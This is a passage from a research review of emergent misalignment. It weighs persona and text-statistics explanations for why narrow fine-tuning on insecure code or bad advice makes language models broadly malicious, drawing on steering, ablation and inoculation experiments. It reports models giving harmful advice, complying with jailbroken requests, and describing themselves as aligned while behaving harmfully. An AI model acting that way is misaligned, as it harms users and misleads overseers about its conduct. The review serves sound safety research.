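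*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity inside the network predicts such relapses better than similarity of wording. This rules out little beyond a crude explanation based on shared words. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar measurement in terms of personas. They trained two chat models on four behaviours, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts each. The further a prompt's "persona vector" was from that of the default assistant, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59. But each vector is the model's average activation when the prompt is placed before 10,000 pieces of web text. It would reflect a persona if the model represents one there, but also anything else about the prompt that persists through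 the text.

### Advice from an evil character

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, varied the character directly. They had GPT-5 play an evil assistant answering users' questions about health, careers and cars. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and, separately, on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice about the same subjects. The evil answers produced far more misalignment on unrelated questions than the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The incorrect advice also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, which the evil answers hardly affected.

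Su and colleagues conclude that models acquire a character, and that the spread of wrong content is an incomplete explanation. But their data do not isolate character, because the prompt for GPT-5 specified "overt malice" and a focus on causing suffering. The evil answers therefore contain much openly malicious text that the incorrect ones lack, and any text-statistics account predicts that training on more malice produces more malice. The comparison would be much more informative if the two datasets gave the same harmful advice and differed only in signs of whether the adviser knew it was harmful.

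The near-zero result for incorrect advice is also specific to this experiment. The same kind of data made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and Betley and colleagues cite rates of up to 40% from other narrow datasets that include bad medical advice. Su and colleagues used small models and a strict definition of misalignment that excludes answers that are only wrong or rude.

One of their results fits the character explanation badly. They also trained models as a flatterer and as a fabulist who invents facts, then framed harmful requests to suit each character. With Llama, the evil model gave usable harmful instructions 76% of the time and the fabulist 72%. With Qwen, both did so 81% of the time. An evil character ought to be much more willing to help with a crime than one that makes things up, so the high rates may come more from weakened safeguards than from the particular character.

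### Numbers, birds and the Terminator

Some datasets contain no malicious statements. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", deleted the instruction, and trained GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences. Numbers such as 666 and 911 appear in them often. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, especially when the test questions used the format of the training data. Sequences produced without the instruction, or by a helpful assistant, led to almost no misalignment in any format.

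Repeatedly writing 666 suggests a certain sort of person, but the number is also common in text about the devil, as 911 is in text about terrorism, so even direct co-occurrence would predict the result. The effect's dependence on format fits an account based on closeness, much as bad advice loses some of its effect when recast as code. A useful control, modeled on the educational dataset, would have the user ask for ominous numbers. Author inference predicts that the request would remove most of the effect.

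Betley and other colleagues later found two further cases, which they call weird generalization. The first is the model that learned archaic bird names and then gave the number of American states as 38. Few old bird books mention the number of states, so a direct link between the two is implausible. An indirect link is more plausible, since old bird names and old facts both appear among old spellings and turns of phrase. A single hidden variable explains the result more simply, but that variable need not represent a person. It could represent the date of the text or the period in which the writer lives. Both explain the result equally well, and no experiment on bird names can separate them when every writer of such text lived in the 1880s.

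The second case is harder for the restricted account. A model trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film behaves like the murderous one of the first when told that it is 1984, the year in which the first film is set. All the training replies were benevolent, so spillover from them should make the model more benevolent in every year, or at least no less so. Instead, its behaviour reverses. Author inference needs only two steps to explain this. The model infers from the replies that the speaker is the Terminator, and it has learned from its corpus what the Terminator was sent to do in 1984.

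(Strictly, the films feature two machines of the same type, so the inferred speaker is already a type of character rather than an individual.)

A defender of the pairwise account could say that training strengthens everything connected with the films, including the killing, and that the date then makes a murderous response the more likely one. This might work if the links had the right strengths, but 1984 does not make other speakers murderous, so the date must have this effect only in combination with the Terminator. This is a three-way regularity between speaker, date and behaviour. The unrestricted account can explain it, since the plots of the films are regularities in text like any other.

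Both cases may have been explained only in hindsight, and six or so hand-picked datasets cannot rule that out. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways, covering eight behaviours. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly picked out a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

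The search favored datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so it is biased against any rule that people can apply by asking who would write such text. The collection could still be used to compare the two explanations fairly if one group of forecasters predicted side effects from the kind of author each dataset suggests, another predicted them from the measured similarity between the data and the test questions, and neither saw the results first.

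### Base models again

Almost all of these experiments started from chat models. The exceptions are two of the four settings that Wichers and colleagues tested, in which they trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B. In one of these, the training replies were programs that pass the single test shown to the model and fail the others. After training with any of four inoculation prompts that asked for such programs, the model wrote more correct programs than after training without one. With two of the prompts, it also wrote more than it had before training. Training with unrelated instructions, such as to avoid C#, worked much worse.

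None of the prompts had made the untrained model cheat, probably because it had not learned to follow instructions. This is a problem for the idea that a prompt works by making the bad reply likely in advance. The model may have learned to connect the request with the reply early in training, since Wichers and colleagues used a chat format that also taught it to follow instructions. In their other base-model setting, which used rude but persuasive replies to Reddit posts, the prompts that produced the most abuse in the untrained model did tend to inoculate best (correlation 0.69).

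These results show that a request can limit what a base model learns from bad examples. They measure only the behaviours in the training data, cheating on tests and rudeness, and not emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* does measure emergent misalignment and calls its three starting models "base models", but in this literature a model described that way may have had post-training.

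Running the educational control on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would fill the gap. If requested and unrequested insecure code made that model equally malicious, the result would count against author inference, because a base model should already have learned from its corpus that helping a teacher is no sign of malice. Defenders of author inference would have to say that sensitivity to intent comes from post-training, which would partly restore the role of the assistant-dependent account. If the request protected the base model, simple spillover would face the same objection as it does in GPT-4o, and its defenders could again reply that a request is also text.

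## Evidence from inside the model

Changing who seems to be speaking always changes some text as well, so text statistics can also explain most behavioural results. Activations provide a different kind of evidence. If a network has a variable for the kind of speaker, researchers should be able to find it, check whether it existed before the narrow fine-tuning, and change the model's behaviour by changing it. Several teams have found directions that meet these conditions, but it is harder to show that the directions represent speakers.

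### Features that rise and fall during fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for features whose activity changes as GPT-4o becomes misaligned. They ran the model on their 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad code or advice, and ranked their autoencoder's features by how much the activity of each had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. Adding the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, makes the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppresses malice in the fine-tuned models. The average rise in this feature's activity perfectly separates the misaligned models in their collection from the others. Its activity also rises when only 5% of the training examples are bad, although the resulting models still score 0% on the misalignment test.

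Another of their tests helps explain why fine-tuning would strengthen this feature. They added it to the original GPT-4o and, without any training, measured how well the model predicted each dataset. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, so the model can fit bad advice better just by becoming more "toxic". Author inference predicts this because a malicious adviser is more likely to write bad advice. Gradient spillover also predicts it, because the dot product between two directions is the same in either order. If strengthening a bad-advice feature also strengthens a toxic one, then adding the toxic direction also strengthens the bad-advice feature, which lowers the loss on bad advice.

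The toxic feature is only part of the explanation. Adding it made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas adding a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. No fine-tuned model had a pattern of bad behaviour that matched the effect of any single feature.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, covers the features whose activity falls. Strengthening the feature whose activity fell most did the most to restore good behaviour. It brought every misaligned model below 1% misalignment, with fewer than 1% incoherent answers. However, weakening features like this in the original GPT-4o often had little effect. OpenAI infers that the toxic features drive misalignment while the helpful ones protect against it.

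This result somewhat supports the assistant-dependent account, since the fine-tuning weakened a feature that the finished Assistant relies on. But the dictionary of features came from the base model, so the feature had a use before post-training created the Assistant. On web pages, it is most active in instructional text and consumer advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore weaken it in a base model too.

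### Directions inherited from pre-training

Researchers can also find directions without an autoencoder, by subtracting one average activation from another. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of work by Chen and colleagues, describes using this method to find vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations produced the corresponding trait.

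When the team added the evil vector during fine-tuning on bad data and removed it afterward, the fine-tuning did not make the model evil. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The vector already makes the model evil enough to fit the data, so training needs to change the weights less. Inoculation prompting may work similarly, with a sentence in place of the vector.

Both models were chat models, so post-training could have created their vectors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for similar directions in base models. They first had three chat models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They defined the assistant axis as a model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average over the roles. Steering a chat model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering often made its responses mystical and theatrical.

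They then had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the role-play answers that the chat version had written, and found nearly identical main directions of variation. This similarity is limited evidence because both versions read the same answers, and a ghost's answers use different words from an analyst's, so any competent language model would distinguish them. The steering results for base models are more convincing. Steering toward the Assistant end of the axis promoted human helpers, such as consultants and coaches, and inhibited spiritual figures. Base models therefore use the direction when they write, and in them it represents a kind of character that predates chatbots.

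*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about where such directions come from. The researchers studied 17 checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during pre-training, from OLMo-3-7B. Since a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet", and let the model continue. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the trait. They computed an evil vector from the remaining continuations, and made vectors for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way.

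The typical length of an activation changes a lot during pre-training, so the team scaled each vector $v$ to the model it was steering:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\mu$ is the average length of that model's activations, and $c$ sets the strength.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the model wrote too poorly for the method to work. Evil was among the first traits to appear, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. The team then added vectors from the base checkpoints to the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and these still produced their traits. Even the earliest vectors worked, although their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3.

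Steering with the real vectors had three to ten times as much effect as steering with random directions of the same size, or with vectors computed from the same continuations after shuffling the labels "malicious" and "kind". The absolute effects were still modest. On the final base checkpoint, the evil vector raised the average evil score from under 2 to about 14 out of 100. Results for evil, the trait that matters most here, were weaker in a second model, Apertus-8B. Its evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

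In OLMo at least, the evil direction seems to have formed in pre-training and carried over into post-training. If emergent misalignment works through such a direction, it should be possible in base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did no narrow fine-tuning, so they could not test this.

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B in the same ways and asked both models the standard eight questions in plain text.

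| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, base version | Misaligned answers, Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 1.84% | 3.41% |
| Insecure code, all weights | 0.06% | 0.34% |
| Bad medical advice, all weights | 21.25% | 22.12% |
| Good medical advice, all weights | 0.88% | 1.00% |

These results add a second base model to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the second model answered in ordinary prose instead of inside a Flask application. They don't support the earlier suggestion that base models end up more misaligned than their post-trained counterparts. The misalignment rates also depend heavily on the training method, which neither a persona nor a text-statistics explanation predicts without further assumptions.

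For the transplant, Drake and Eberstadt computed the direction that separates a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones, then added it to another model that shared only its pre-training with the first. Over three training runs, the recipient gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In the largest run, the rate was 3.55% with the transplanted direction and 0.38% with a direction representing sentiment. The effect is therefore real but small. A fourth training run produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

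Removing a direction had a larger effect. In the Instruct model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random one left it at about 22%. Removing the direction taken from insecure-code training did not help. Subtracting the direction during training, the reverse of Anthropic's vaccine, raised misalignment from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model, apparently because training compensated for the subtraction.

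When Drake and Eberstadt steered a base model along the direction, it mostly became incoherent. They conclude that a base model can represent this persona without being able to express it. The format may matter, though, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered base models and got readable stories about a murderous character named Alex.

### Speaker or kind of text

A direction can exist before post-training and cause malicious output without representing a speaker. Researchers name directions based on further evidence, some of which is weak.

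Wang and colleagues support their interpretation of the toxic persona feature with the web passages and chats that activate it most, the comically evil answers it produces, and its closeness to words about killing and attacks. Their best evidence comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chat model's restrictions. Some jailbreaks describe a lawless character for the model to play, and others use different tricks, such as claiming to need the answer for historical research. If one picks a jailbreak of each type at random, the feature is more active on the one with the character 93% of the time. Both types ask for forbidden answers, so the feature must respond to something else, which could be the character or the crude language in which people usually write such characters.

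The web passages are more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues describe them as quotations from morally questionable characters. One passage, a conversation in which two wartime airmen laugh about firing at mansions, fits that description well. Another is a newspaper report about an award for the year's most sexist remarks. A journalist who lists sexist remarks is not necessarily sexist, so a feature for the writer's character should be inactive on this passage. A feature for the character of the person quoted should be active, but so should a feature for text that contains offensive remarks. Several of the other nine features that control misalignment are labeled as kinds of text, such as scathing reviews, first-person narrative and miscellaneous fiction.

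GPT-5, which OpenAI used to interpret the features, first labelled the "assistant persona" feature "explanatory content". OpenAI renamed it partly because it is the most active feature on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. It is also more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers the same question as a user. But the Assistant usually writes clear, practical advice, so the speaker and the kind of text are correlated in ordinary chats. Other features that restored good behaviour had labels such as answers in question-and-answer pages, financial or legal documents, and sad news.

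The vectors from OLMo raise a different problem. In the texts about Alex, a narrator describes a malicious person without seeming malicious. Yet the resulting vector makes the finished assistant malicious in its own voice. A variable for the current speaker should not carry over from a character who is only described. The direction might instead represent a trait that the model can give to any character, including the Assistant, which would still fit a persona account. It might also represent harm as a theme.

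Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried two other formats, short stories and dialogues in which Alex speaks. Each evil vector also raised evil scores on the other formats, though one of these effects was not statistically significant. The cosines between the vectors were all below 0.5, so the format strongly affects which direction the method finds. The team does not try to define a persona precisely, and counts any behavioural disposition as one.

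Any vector computed from malicious and harmless answers is open to the same doubt, because the answers differ in their words as well as in who might have written them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, concede that their direction may partly encode content or style. Their experiment shows that a direction can still be used to control a model without knowing what it represents. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice and traced which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, pushed activations along the direction. In the finance model, replacing the output of five such heads with that of the original model cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5%. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, misalignment was 55.3%.

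### The same words from two speakers

To find a direction for the speaker, researchers would ideally change the speaker and leave the words alone. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the independent researcher Nadaf comes close to this. Nadaf first had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer a question under a neutral prompt that mentions no particular speaker. The model then read its answer twice. One reading followed a description of a writer whose guidance is reckless and harmful, and the other followed a description of a writer whose guidance is cautious and helpful. For each pair of readings, Nadaf calculated

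$$\delta = \bar{h}_{\text{reckless}} - \bar{h}_{\text{careful}},$$

where each term is the average activation over the tokens of the answer. These tokens were identical in both readings, so the difference can come only from what preceded them.

Nadaf used twelve pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each domain. All the combinations of a domain's four directions form a small *subspace*. Nadaf compared subspaces using an overlap measure that is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, while random subspaces would give about 0.0008. The model therefore represents a reckless medical writer and a reckless programmer in much the same way. Author inference needs this kind of similarity, because the model has to infer from bad code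 how its author would answer other questions.

Recklessness might still be a matter of style. To check, Nadaf repeated the procedure with contrasts of style, such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and with contrasts of topic. The style subspaces overlapped between domains even more (0.80), presumably because formality looks much the same in medicine and in code. The more useful question was whether the reckless-writer directions lie inside the style directions. Nadaf combined the four domains into a "core" of eight directions for each type of contrast and calculated

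$$\frac{1}{8}\,\bigl\lVert U_{\text{persona}}^{\top} U_{\text{style}} \bigr\rVert_F^2 = 0.182.$$

The columns of each matrix $U$ are a core's eight directions, and the result is the share of the persona core that the style core covers. About 82% of the persona core therefore lies outside the style core, and about 90% lies outside the topic core. Nadaf had decided beforehand to treat the persona core as a separate object only if the overlap was below 0.30. The overlap with style is still more than a hundred times what chance would give, which suggests that the model also predicts slightly different writing from a reckless author.

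The test rules out only the styles it included. Satire and villains' dialogue are more serious rival explanations than formality, given the features that Wang and colleagues found.

The words before the answer also differ, because only one description mentions recklessness and harm. While processing the answer, the model may still represent a general concept of harm from the prompt, or may be predicting that harmful text comes next. A description of a speaker is also text, like a teacher's request for insecure code. The persona vectors of Zhao and colleagues have the same limitation.

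| Control | Explanation it tests | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any disturbance of this size makes the model misbehave | Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Drake and Eberstadt, Nadaf |
| Shuffled labels | Any division of the same texts gives such a vector | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| Sentiment direction | The direction represents sentiment | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Jailbreaks with and without a character | The feature responds to any attempt to get forbidden answers | Wang and colleagues |
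| Description, dialogue and story | The direction belongs to one format | Moskvoretskii and colleagues |
| Style and topic directions | The direction represents register or subject | Nadaf |
| Same answer after different descriptions | The direction represents the content of the answer | Nadaf |

A stricter test would vary the speaker and the harmfulness of the words independently. A doctor might quote dangerous advice in order to warn against it, and a poisoner might give a correct recipe for soup. A direction that represents the speaker should be active for the poisoner and inactive for the doctor, while one that represents harmful text should do the reverse. Researchers could also teach a model in advance that one invented name belongs to a reckless adviser and another to a careful one, so that the prompt would need only the name and no words about harm. It would be reasonable to call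 a direction that passed both tests a persona, or at least a speaker's trait, though defenders of the unrestricted text-statistics account could accept this too.

### Inference and accumulation

Nadaf uses the subspace to compare two explanations of emergent misalignment. The first is author inference, which Nadaf calls *inference*. The second is *accumulation*, in which fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of these changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf argues that the two accounts disagree about whether the link between narrow and broad behaviour exists before training, whether broad misalignment can form without one particular subspace, and whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects strengthens or weakens the effect.

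The test of the first disagreement concerns a single step of training. For each test question, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length and defined the margin

$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer}).$$

If $L$ is the fine-tuning loss on some dataset, the first step changes the weights in the direction $u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$, because the Adam optimizer initially changes every weight by about the same amount. The margin then rises at the rate

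$$R = \nabla M \cdot u.$$

A positive $R$ means that the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

In 69% of 75 groups of related questions, the first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code requested for a class. But the difference was only about 7% as large as what the two steps have in common. On a measure that ignores gradient size, a step on insecure code pushed towards misaligned answers less strongly (0.019) than a step on harmless chat (0.023) or on scrambled insecure-code data (0.032). Most of the first step's effect therefore has nothing to do with intent.

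The finished models do not show the expected difference either. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. The gradient result is statistically clear, but the tendency it measures is small and did not show up in what these models wrote.

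To study the spread of bad data, Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of four subjects and compared it with a model made by adding together the weight changes from four single-subject models, which together had seen the same data. The mixture raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 more than the summed model did. Author inference could naturally explain this, since someone who gives bad medical advice may just be ignorant of medicine, whereas someone who gives harmful advice on four subjects is more likely to mean harm. But the result changes sign when Nadaf uses the full margin, which subtracts the log-probability of the aligned answers, because the mixture also made those answers more likely. In freely written answers, the mixture's misalignment rate of 27% was not reliably higher than the single-subject average of 15%.

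Nadaf concludes that the evidence favours inference, though a broad drift remains that does not depend on intent. Even if this is right, accumulation is easier to rule out than the restricted text-statistics account. Feature-superposition geometry exists before fine-tuning begins, so gradient spillover also predicts a link at the first step.

### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf's removal experiment looks like much stronger evidence. When Nadaf removed the reckless-writer directions from the activations during fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero across all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions at the same layers left misalignment at 27.5%. But this control does not match how much of a typical activation lies in the removed directions, so removing the reckless-writer directions may have disturbed the model more.

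The subspace also overlaps with the assistant axis, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing it might have prevented misalignment by affecting the Assistant in general. Nadaf took the overlapping part out of the subspace, repeated the experiment, and again found no misalignment. When the subspace was removed only while an already misaligned model was answering, misalignment fell by about 36%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more while a model is becoming misaligned than afterwards.

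The main difficulty is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.90 to zero. This score depends on the same judgements as the misalignment rate, so it would fall if the answers improved overall. Still, a model that has not learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalize from, so the drop to zero is weaker evidence for a shared variable than it first appears. The directions may be necessary for broad misalignment specifically, or for portraying any harmful adviser, including the one in the training data. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

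Adding the directions to the original model avoids this problem, because it involves no training. As Nadaf increased their strength, misalignment rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misalignment. The directions can therefore make a model broadly malicious, but this does not show that ordinary fine-tuning causes misalignment through them.

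All of these results come from one instruction-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. The OLMo vectors make it plausible that these directions form in pre-training, but those vectors come from a different contrast and may not be the same directions. Nadaf considers extracting the subspace from a base model the most valuable remaining measurement. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B would be a good candidate, since fine-tuning it on bad medical advice made about a fifth of its answers misaligned. Researchers could look for the reckless-writer directions in that model and remove them during the same fine-tuning. If the model then learned to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious elsewhere, broad misalignment would depend on those directions even in a model with no trained Assistant.

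## Whether the changed model behaves like one character

Nadaf found similar reckless-writer directions in four unrelated subjects, so a single change could in principle alter a model's behaviour in all of them. Whether ordinary fine-tuning makes such a change should show in the model's behaviour. A person who cheats clients and enjoys cruelty usually keeps both traits when the subject changes. If fine-tuning gives a model such a character, its bad traits should appear together, in prose as well as in code, and its descriptions of itself should match those traits. If fine-tuning only strengthens whatever is close to the training data, bad behaviour should fade as questions get further from that data, and a model could be vicious on one subject and harmless on another.

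Neither prediction is strict. Marks and colleagues say they are not claiming a single coherent persona, and spillover can reach far if the features involved are close together. Telling the two explanations apart therefore depends largely on how fast the behaviour fades and which traits change together.

### How fast malice fades with distance

The main evidence for fading is the correlation of −0.73 that Li and colleagues found between distance and malice. It is an average over twelve settings: four models trained on insecure code, four on bad medical advice, two on reckless sports advice and two on risky financial advice. The starting models were all post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families.

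The correlation also makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the malice scores in groups of up to 20, and appear to have calculated the correlation from these averages. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual prompts. If the relationship is roughly linear and the scatter is independent, a correlation of $r$ between single prompts becomes

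$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/20}}$$

between groups of 20. A group correlation of 0.73 then corresponds to about 0.23 for single prompts, which means that distance explains some 5% of the differences between them. The trend is real, but most of what makes one prompt more dangerous than another lies elsewhere.

The correlation also depends on how distance between activations is measured. In the Gemma model trained on insecure code, it changes sign when straight-line distance is used instead of the angle. That model's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures differences in length.

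A predictor that uses more of the activation does better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, researchers tried to predict fine-tuned Qwen models' harmlessness and alignment scores on each question from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. They measured how strongly each question's activation lay along 150 random directions and fitted a regression to those measurements. The regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores on held-out questions.

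They obtained results in this range from both the original instruct models and the base models underneath them. A base model's representation of a question therefore already contains information about how badly a later, fine-tuned assistant will answer it. That information could be the topic, how open-ended the question is, or what sort of person usually answers such questions. The regression does not distinguish these, so the result fits both accounts.

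The fine-tuned models had not simply gone back to behaving like base models, since scores for the base model's answers correlated with the fine-tuned model's scores at only about 0.30. The fine-tuning dataset also affected which questions the same starting model went wrong on.

The study also found that fine-tuning shifted activations on test questions in much the same directions as activations on training prompts. The shifts were more alike when activations on the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this prior overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. This pattern fits spillover well. It would also fit a change in a speaker variable if the model already represented the speakers of similar conversations in similar ways.

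The result from one dataset is hard to explain by author inference. The researchers collected human answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and made one dataset from the highest-voted answer to each question and another from the most down-voted. The down-voted answers caused more broad misalignment, as one would expect, but the highest-voted ones also caused some, even though people who write a community's favorite answers are not obviously malicious. Perhaps chemists on the site write curtly, and training on their answers makes the Assistant somewhat less cautious without making it malicious.

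### Measuring a prompted villain from the wrong place

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The correlation averaged −0.745 after fine-tuning and −0.082 under the instruction. The large differences between models are one problem with this comparison, and the point from which the team measured distance is another.

The natural reference point for a fine-tuned model is its training data. A model that has only been told to be evil has no such data, and Li and colleagues seem to have kept insecure code as the reference point. But the instruction gives no reason to expect more evil in response to a prompt resembling a coding task than to one about holidays, so we should expect a correlation near zero whichever account is right.

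The problem is clearer in the models that saw eight evil answers as examples, because their malice *rose* with distance from insecure code. The examples answered ordinary questions about topics such as boredom and dinner parties, so chat prompts far from code are probably closer to them. If malice fades with distance from the examples, it should therefore rise with distance from code. Measuring distance from the examples would test this, and a negative correlation between that distance and malice would make the prompted persona and the fine-tuned model look alike.

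### One lesson in two formats

Misalignment fell by 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, which is harder to reconcile with the model behaving like one character. They also rewrote the dataset of unpopular tastes. In the new version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the original sentence about out-of-tune recorder solos. A character who really liked those solos would still like them when answering in code.

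A defender of author inference can argue that the function is weaker evidence about its author. Programmers often write functions that return silly sentences, and few people think those sentences reveal much about the programmer. This argument is plausible for a function about recorder solos, but less plausible for one that gives dangerous medical conclusions to a person who asked for a working program. Blinded readers could rate how much each version reveals about its writer. If their ratings predicted the drop in misalignment better than distance did, author inference would gain some support.

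Li and colleagues also looked for a single direction behind all the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had earlier compared a fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, and found nearly the same direction after training on different sets of advice. The directions no longer agree when the training sets include code.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine between directions |
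|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

If each direction consists of a common part plus an unrelated remainder, the cosine between two directions equals the common part's share of the squared length. That share would then be about three quarters for medical and financial advice, less than half for medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code, and zero for medical advice and insecure code.

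The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If that second direction were irrelevant to the medical model, removing it should have made little difference. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is hard to say whether the insecure-code direction had been limiting misaligned answers or whether removing almost any direction would have increased them.

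This need not contradict Nadaf, whose subspace for reckless writers overlapped across domains that included code, because the two methods measure different things. Nadaf presented identical answers after descriptions of two different writers, while Li and colleagues compared two sets of answers that differ in wording. An insecure-code model's misaligned answers may differ from its aligned ones in how much they resemble code. Nadaf also used several directions for each domain, and two datasets could push a model along different directions from one shared set. The cosines do rule out a single evil direction that every kind of narrow training strengthens.

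### Self-descriptions that contradict behaviour

A character should also show in what a model writes about itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and tested each model on 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. They then showed each model pairs of descriptions of AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

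After training on risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice, the models picked the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, they picked the aligned description every time. The second group was not better behaved. When the researchers kept the most harmful of ten answers to each question, the legal and security models gave a harmful answer to 92% and 97% of the questions, and the three models in the first group to 87–93%. (Keeping the worst of ten inflates these rates a good deal. A 20% risk on every single answer would produce 89%.)

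In another test, each model received one of its own answers and an invented alternative, and had to choose the one it would be more likely to write. As a check, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the same data, and it showed a milder version of the same division.

| Training data (Llama 3.1 70B) | Chose the misaligned description | Chose its own harmful answer over a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
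| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |

The answer test adds less than it seems to, because the researchers always paired a model's own answer with one of opposite harmfulness. A model can therefore choose "correctly" by preferring harmful answers, or harmless ones, without recognising its own writing. The Qwen model trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful, so it usually chose the harmless option in both cases. Both tests therefore mostly measure whether a model prefers to present itself as harmful or harmless.

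Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent-persona" models and the second "inverted-persona" models. A persona account predicts the first group, because a malicious character would describe itself as malicious and needs no access to the network's workings to do so. The researchers suggest that training the second group strengthened traits that produce harm without much affecting those that govern self-description. A preliminary analysis of activations is consistent with this, as the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model.

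A persona theorist could also answer that some villains lie. A programmer who hides security holes from a client has a reason to claim to be trustworthy, while someone who recommends skipping skydiving lessons is openly reckless. But bad legal advice seems no more secretive than bad financial advice, and the two produced opposite self-descriptions. A competent liar should also have hidden its misalignment consistently, but the inverted models rated their own misalignment at 0.28–0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

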